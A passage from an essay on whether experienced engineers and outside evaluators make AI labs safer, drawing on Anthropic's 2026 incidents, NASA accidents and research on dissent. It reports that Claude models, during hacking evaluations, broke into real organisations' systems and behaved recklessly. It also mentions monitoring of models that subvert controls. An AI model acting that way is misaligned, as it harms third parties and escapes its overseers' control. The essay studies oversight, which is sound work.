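A calculation shows how little a canary group may reveal. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally poor, and a fault makes half of the answers it touches poor. The team grades *n* answers from the canary group and *n* from everyone else. Call the normal rate of poor answers *p* and the rate with the fault *q*. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs roughly:

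*n* = 7.8 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

| Share of answers the fault touches | Poor answers overall | Answers to grade in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.36% | about 59,000 |
| 16% | 12.2% | about 230 |

The team would find the fault in a morning at 16%, but at 0.8% it could follow the procedure perfectly and still release the fault to everyone. An engineer from a payments company would bring the habit of staged release, but the lab would also need a better way of measuring answers, which she is unlikely to have learned there. Anthropic's remedies were mostly improvements in measurement. It developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

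Good practices can also conflict. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, which is a sensible use of least privilege, but this stopped them from seeing faulty answers they needed to examine. Mature companies face the same conflict and have had longer to find compromises, such as letting customers agree to share a particular conversation.

### The security drive of 2026 and what it missed

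In early April 2026, when Gudanets and Patil were about six months into their jobs, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the effort, which took priority over other work where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

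Many of the results would be familiar to a bank's security department. Anthropic gave fewer people and programs permanent access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, made its internal services verify one another before communicating, and retired old infrastructure.

This is the best evidence that a lab can adopt the discipline on a large scale. It is less clear how much credit belongs to people from mature industries. The security team, led by an outsider by profession, started the effort, but Anthropic says the reason was that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A security chief who had spent his whole career in AI research might have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic also hasn't published figures, such as the number of break-ins or the length of outages, that would show how well the effort worked.

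In the same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, which are the practice tasks and the programs that score them. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and mistakes had built up in messy code. The freeze lasted about a month. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings, and staff had to recertify each one they fixed. These measures are change control, but Anthropic introduced them only after the problems had become serious.

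The drive missed Anthropic's evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had, during tests of their hacking ability, gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The contractor Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Fortune (2026) attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies.

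The organisational causes were ordinary. Nobody checked every route to the internet before the tests began, nobody monitored these runs as they happened, and neither company read the records closely enough afterwards. Anthropic later wrote that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Several layers can help a great deal, because if three independent checks each miss one mistake in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all of them. But that protection is lost if two companies each skip a check because they assume the other has done it.

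Anthropic moved quickly once it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday and the public on Thursday. Following what it called "a blameless postmortem culture", Anthropic approached the repairs as though it alone were responsible. A company with no experience of handling incidents would probably have taken longer and argued more about who was at fault.

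The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in a letter that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. His office also objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found test runs that its first review had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so the earliest known failure had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much wider search that followed, which Anthropic says found nothing else as serious.

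A less visible lapse had lasted longer. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report, says these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Patil and Gudanets were at the company for more than half of that time.

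### Why the timing settles little

On the dates alone, the senior hires look like a disappointment.

| Failure | Began | Ended or came to light | Gudanets and Patil at Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults in serving Claude | August 2025 | September 2025 | Not when it began |
| Filters not running on contractors' chats | May 2025 | April 2026 | For the second half |
| Test environments open to the internet | January 2026 or earlier | July and August 2026 | Yes |

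But a lab can have more known failures while becoming more careful. Suppose it runs 10,000 tests a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong, so there are ten failures, of which staff notice three. The lab then hires experienced engineers, who halve the failure rate and raise the share of failures that staff notice to 90%. Meanwhile, the lab increases its testing to 40,000 tests a year. Twenty now go wrong and staff notice 18, so the public hears of six times as many failures as before. Something like this could have happened at Anthropic, which more than doubled its staff between the end of 2025 and September 2026 and used its models for far more work as they became much better at hacking.

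Companies also tend to look for a reliability chief after a period of poor reliability, and such periods usually end anyway. If Claude's answers had become steadier in the winter after Patil joined, that would have been equally weak evidence in his favour. The new leaders also may not have controlled the systems that failed. Patil's job included security, but it isn't public who was responsible for checking the environments that contractors built. The reinforcement learning environments, where many mistakes had accumulated, depended on infrastructure that Anthropic had assigned to McCandlish.

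The failures do show that experienced leaders are not enough on their own. Companies that handle payments have worried for decades about suppliers with weak security, yet during its drive Anthropic overlooked a supplier that was testing how well the company's unreleased models could hack. The engineers had probably put most of their effort into the risks they knew best, thieves and faulty servers. Anthropic itself wrote in July that a test environment full of fictional targets may appear low-risk, and that it needed to change how it thought about these threats.

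### Reliable systems can be dangerous

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that people often confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other, because the specification may be wrong or parts that each work correctly may combine in unexpected ways.

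Her examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999. Investigators concluded that it had most likely crashed because its legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent. Sensors in the legs registered the jolt, as engineers knew they might, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified, so making any of them more reliable would not have saved the lander.

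Engineers from web companies are mostly experts in reliability. Suppose a lab promises customers that Claude will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The safety team wants a monitor that suspends the service whenever it detects signs of a serious attack. A false alarm that suspended the service for an hour would break the promise. An engineer whose bonus depends on availability has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, and she can sincerely call this an improvement. Both the discipline claim and the dilution claim would then be true of her decision.

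Anthropic's changing view of the 2026 incidents fits Leveson's distinction. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than a failure in the models' values. In September, after a closer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly. It still believed none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Better security engineering would therefore probably have prevented all four break-ins, but the models would have been just as reckless, and Anthropic might not have found out until another barrier failed.

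Some mature industries specialise in safety. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals are used to starting with the loss they want to avoid and working backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. The leaders in the table of senior hires came instead from search, photo-sharing, streaming and payments, and they know a great deal about outages and theft. Outages are common, visible within minutes and usually reversible, so engineers get plenty of practice and learn quickly from their mistakes. But a lab can't undo the theft of its model weights, and it can't rely on repeated experience to learn how to prevent catastrophes.

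### Mature organisations get used to danger

Even an industry with long experience of deadly risks can gradually stop noticing them. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, a joint in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven crew members died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decision to launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had accused them of breaking the rules to keep to a schedule.

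Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints, although the design allowed for no damage. When they first saw it, they analysed it, found a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle's safe return made the next instance easier to accept, and by 1985 they regarded damage that had once alarmed them as normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that NASA had repeated the pattern.

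Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had change control, formal reviews before every flight and thousands of pages of records. These procedures helped spread a mistaken judgment about risk, because each review started from the risks that earlier reviews had accepted. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold. They had a strong suspicion but incomplete data, and engineers at NASA were expected to support their arguments with numbers. The booster company's managers overruled their own engineers.

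A lab that adopts a mature industry's discipline could also adopt this weakness. Formal sign-off protects well against careless changes, but it can also turn an open question into a settled one. Suppose a lab's monitoring system misses 2% of dangerous requests, and a review records this as acceptable for the current model. The next model is more capable, so each missed request could do more harm, but the team sees the same 2% and the same signature and moves on without breaking any rule. Someone who joined last week might ask why 2% is acceptable, but someone who has been through fifty such reviews probably wouldn't.

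Something similar may have begun to happen at Anthropic. The company found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about reinforcement-learning environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Overwork could explain this. But if nine warnings out of ten are false, reviewers also learn to expect the tenth to be false, and an engineer who spent ten years answering alarms at a web company may be especially prone to this habit.

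## What decides whether outsiders are heard, and would outside reviewers do better?

A recruit who asks why it is acceptable to miss 2% of dangerous requests helps the lab only if someone with power over the release takes her question seriously. That depends on how well her team thinks it is doing, what she risks by speaking up, whether anyone backs her up, and what authority she has. A lab can also let people it doesn't employ ask such questions. They risk less by asking, but they don't know the lab's systems as well.

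### When a team takes a newcomer's advice

Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine studied when teams accept a newcomer's proposal in *Minority Influence in Work Teams* (2004). Teams of three monitored simulated aircraft. The experimenters let some teams choose between two strategies and assigned one to the rest. After one round, they told each team that it had done well or badly. They then replaced one member with a newcomer who was secretly working for the experimenters and who proposed the strategy the team had not used. Teams were more likely to accept the proposal if they had been told they did badly, and also if they had not chosen the original strategy themselves.

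A successful team sees little reason to change, and a team that chose its own strategy can't change it without admitting a mistake. Someone who doubts that Anthropic should build frontier AI faces both obstacles, because the founders chose that strategy and the company's revenue has grown enormously since, although commercial success doesn't show that the strategy is safe. An engineer who proposed stricter checks on test environments in August 2026, just after the company had disclosed its break-ins, would have had a much easier time being heard. A lab that wants to learn from outsiders should therefore put them on teams that are reviewing a failure, or on new projects whose members haven't yet settled on a plan.

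Outsiders are also more likely to be heard if the team regards them as members of the group. Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine (2005) had small groups make paper sailboats, then moved a member who knew a different method to another group. Groups were more likely to adopt a better method if they shared an identity with the person who brought it. This fits the pilot-selection experiment, in which teams mostly failed to use what a stranger knew. A security engineer's colleagues may listen to her more once they believe she shares their goals, even if she thinks they are pursuing them badly.

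### What it costs to speak

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question, without suffering for it. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for feedback, and teams that did so performed better. Once she accounted for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own ability did not predict how much it learned.

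These are correlations, and performing well may make teams more relaxed about mistakes. But the distinction between psychological safety and confidence is useful for a lab whose staff believe they are outstanding people doing urgent work. They can be very sure of one another and still be afraid to ask a question that might make them look foolish.

People in the same team can also face different risks when they speak up. Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller where the doctors in charge invited other people's views and showed they valued them. At an AI lab, researchers probably have something like the doctors' status. A researcher who doubts the founders' view of AI risk may therefore find it easier to object than a security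 engineer who shares that view. An engineer who reports to a senior executive will also find it easier than one who reports to the manager of the product she is criticising.

An employee on a friendly team still faces a financial cost for falling out with the company. Fore cites an estimate that 598 Anthropic employees other than the founders had stakes worth more than $100 million at the offering price.

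### One dissenter or two

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s how much one ally can help a person resist a majority. He asked students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Everyone else in the room worked for him, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them about 37% of the time. If one other person gave the right answer, the students went wrong only about a quarter as often. Even when that person gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's, the students' errors fell to 9%. When an ally switched to the majority's answers halfway through, errors rose abruptly.

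Allies help people keep their own opinion but don't necessarily help them persuade anyone else. Serge Moscovici and colleagues (1969) had two people who were secretly working for them call blue slides green in groups of six. The other four said "green" in about 8% of their answers when the pair did this every time, and in about 1% when the pair wavered. The colour of a slide is unusually easy to check, so a consistent pair might do better on a question about AI, where colleagues have more reason to doubt their own judgement.

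How often a dissenter has an ally depends on how a lab distributes its dissenters. Suppose an employee who doubts the founders' strategy attends meetings with five randomly chosen colleagues.

| Share of staff who have the same doubts | Chance that at least one of the other five does |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 25% | 76% |

If 10% of the staff share her doubts, she will be the only sceptic in about three out of five meetings. The lab could invite sceptics in pairs, which would leave more meetings with no sceptic but fewer with only one. Asch's results suggest that this would often be better, since a lone sceptic may say nothing.

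### The power to stop a release

An employee with the authority to stop a release doesn't have to persuade a majority. Suppose a security engineer reviews 100 releases, five of which would cause a serious accident, and she objects to four of those five and to ten of the safe ones. If she can only comment, and managers act on a random quarter of her objections, they prevent one accident and needlessly delay two or three releases. If she can stop a release herself, she prevents four accidents and needlessly delays ten releases. The authority prevents three more accidents but causes about seven and a half more delays, so it is worth giving her if an accident does more harm than two and a half delays.

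This calculation doesn't account for managers who can tell her good objections from her bad ones and so could get most of the benefit while keeping the decision. But when the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. An engineer who can only comment has to convince the product manager that the release is dangerous. If the release needs her signature, the manager has to convince her that it is safe, and will probably bring her the test results earlier.

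On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers studying the impact wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but NASA managers did not pursue their requests. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, concluded later that year that managers should have required proof that the wing was safe, but engineers had instead had to prove it was unsafe. The photographs might have helped them do that.

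NASA had plenty of safety staff, but the shuttle programme paid for much of their work, and the inquiry found that they had said little in the meetings that mattered. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions. NASA's headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. The inquiry also praised the US Navy's reactor programme, where leaders examined a question harder themselves if they heard no minority opinion.

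A lab could apply the same principle by having a security team, rather than the team launching a model, decide whether the launch can skip a required test. The security team's members would still be employees who know the systems well, but their budget and bonuses would not depend on the launch date. However, they would own shares in the company, so they would be less independent of it than NASA's engineers, who did not profit from shuttle flights.

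A leader can overrule even a strong independent objection. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't show who was right about the risk. Although the objection failed, NASA's top officials all knew about it, and Griffin had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

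### Reviewers who don't work for the lab

An outside reviewer can criticise a lab without risking a promotion or valuable shares. Under current terms, though, reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish criticism but can't stop a release.

| Outsiders | Who chooses them | What they see | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, with some exceptions | No release |
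| Four organisations at OpenAI | OpenAI | Models, records and staff relevant to agreed questions | No release |
| Directors appointed by Anthropic's trust | The trustees | What executives bring to the board, and what directors ask for | Any release, if a majority of the board agrees |
| Anthropic's trustees | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Mostly what the company tells them | No release directly, but they can change directors |
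| Religious scholars | Anthropic | Private discussions and some unpublished research | Nothing |

There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses a reviewer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor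 contributed on its own. A smoke reading is also easier to check than a judgement about whether a model is safe.

Reviewers also need to know enough to notice a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release comes too late, because a model can do serious damage while a company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which someone testing only the model can't see. Apollo does such testing for AI companies, so it benefits if people accept the argument. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during the labs' own tests, so a reviewer who saw only released models would have missed them.

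### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the non-profit METR had begun work. Evaluators must not own shares in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops and office space, and that employees may tell them what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

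According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

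METR can't stop a lab's decisions, but its right to publish partly makes up for this, because executives may decide more carefully if they know METR will describe what they did. Its involvement can also help before it publishes anything. While collecting records for METR, for example, Anthropic found test runs it had missed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few people. Six evaluators in a company of 5,300 would each have nearly 900 employees to keep up with. He adds that any authority METR has lasts only as long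 as Anthropic allows.

METR's staff are therefore independent of Anthropic's payroll but not of its founders' social circle. They also tend to share the founders' belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which is probably why they do this work. That belief may make them stricter judges of whether Anthropic takes enough care, but it makes them less likely to notice if everyone in the circle has overestimated a danger or looked for the wrong one. An aviation engineer who had never met any of them might be better at noticing such mistakes, even as an Anthropic employee.

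Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom some governments station inside banks. Those supervisors, however, work for the state, and the bank can neither choose nor remove them. Even so, they can become too close to the people they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. He reported in 2009 that supervisors had often deferred to the banks and that Fed staff were afraid to speak up. Evaluators who spend years at a lab will learn more about it, but they will also be socialised much as its employees are. Replacing some of them each year would slow this, though those who left would take knowledge with them.

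### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different task for each. For example, METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

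Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

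In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for using what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers can learn that something is missing but perhaps not what it is.

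The restrictions on conversation are probably the most damaging. An assessor facing a hidden profile can't ask for the right document without knowing that the crucial fact exists. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". But an engineer may keep the fact to herself if she must first become an approved contact or have OpenAI join the conversation.

Mowshowitz still thinks that OpenAI chose good assessors and that their work is worth having. He cites a report by The Information that one of them, Goodfire, rejected a possible takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. But he compares Goodfire's work to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and expert contractors don't provide the same check as a critic who reports to the public.

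### Making the access compulsory

By the end of November, both companies had let evaluators in but could largely set the terms themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs' existing promise had not fully held up in practice, since even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect.

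A law could prevent companies from dropping evaluators after an unwelcome report and change how they get them in the first place. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the company also proposes rating and assigning evaluators, so that labs can't shop around for a lenient one, and giving the authorities power to block risky models. The Gujarat experiment supports assigning evaluators. No such law exists yet, so Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

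### Directors and trustees

Unlike evaluators, a board of directors can stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its right to appoint directors to bring in people from outside AI, including Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Its trustees have included the heads of a global health charity and a foreign-policy institute. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, so they have no financial stake to lose if they annoy its executives.

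But directors and trustees work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they can't object to a shortened test if nobody tells them about it. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Legal power may not be enough either. OpenAI's board gave way to its staff that year, and Anthropic's founders can dissolve the trust if shareholders back them.

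thezvi expects the trust to gain power as the founders leave, but thinks that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. That need not be a weakness if someone else supplies the technical knowledge. Directors could meet METR's team without executives present, and could ask to hear from any security engineer whom a manager had overruled. The engineer would bring the facts and the directors would bring the authority to act on them.

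OpenAI has tried to combine authority with expertise in a board committee. In 2024 it gave its Safety and Security Committee, led by the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Kolter came from outside the company's management but worked in the field, so he was better able than most directors to judge a technical warning and less likely to bring a perspective that AI researchers lacked.

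### Anthropic's religious scholars

Anthropic has also sought advice from people with very different training. The Indian Express reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025. Dozens of scholars from around the world have since attended private meetings about how to give Claude good values and whether it might be conscious. Many had to sign agreements not to reveal the company's unpublished research.

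These scholars were outsiders by profession, and often by belief and social network too, so one might have expected them to challenge the company. Many arrived doubting that an AI model could have feelings or awareness. Of the 20 thinkers the reporter interviewed, many came away ready to take the possibility seriously, and at least a few were convinced. The meetings seem to have changed the scholars' minds about Claude, and may also have changed Anthropic's ideas about how to train it.

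The scholars may have been right to change their minds, since they had heard evidence and arguments that were new to them. But Olah chose his first contact, the Catholic theologian Charles Camosy, partly because he seemed open-minded about AI consciousness and a "safe person" to discuss it with. This was a sensible way to begin an awkward conversation, but a poor way to find out whether the company was mistaken, because people who think the whole question is foolish were less likely to be invited. If Anthropic wants the strongest objections to its view of Claude, it will have to invite some of those people too and let them publish what they think.
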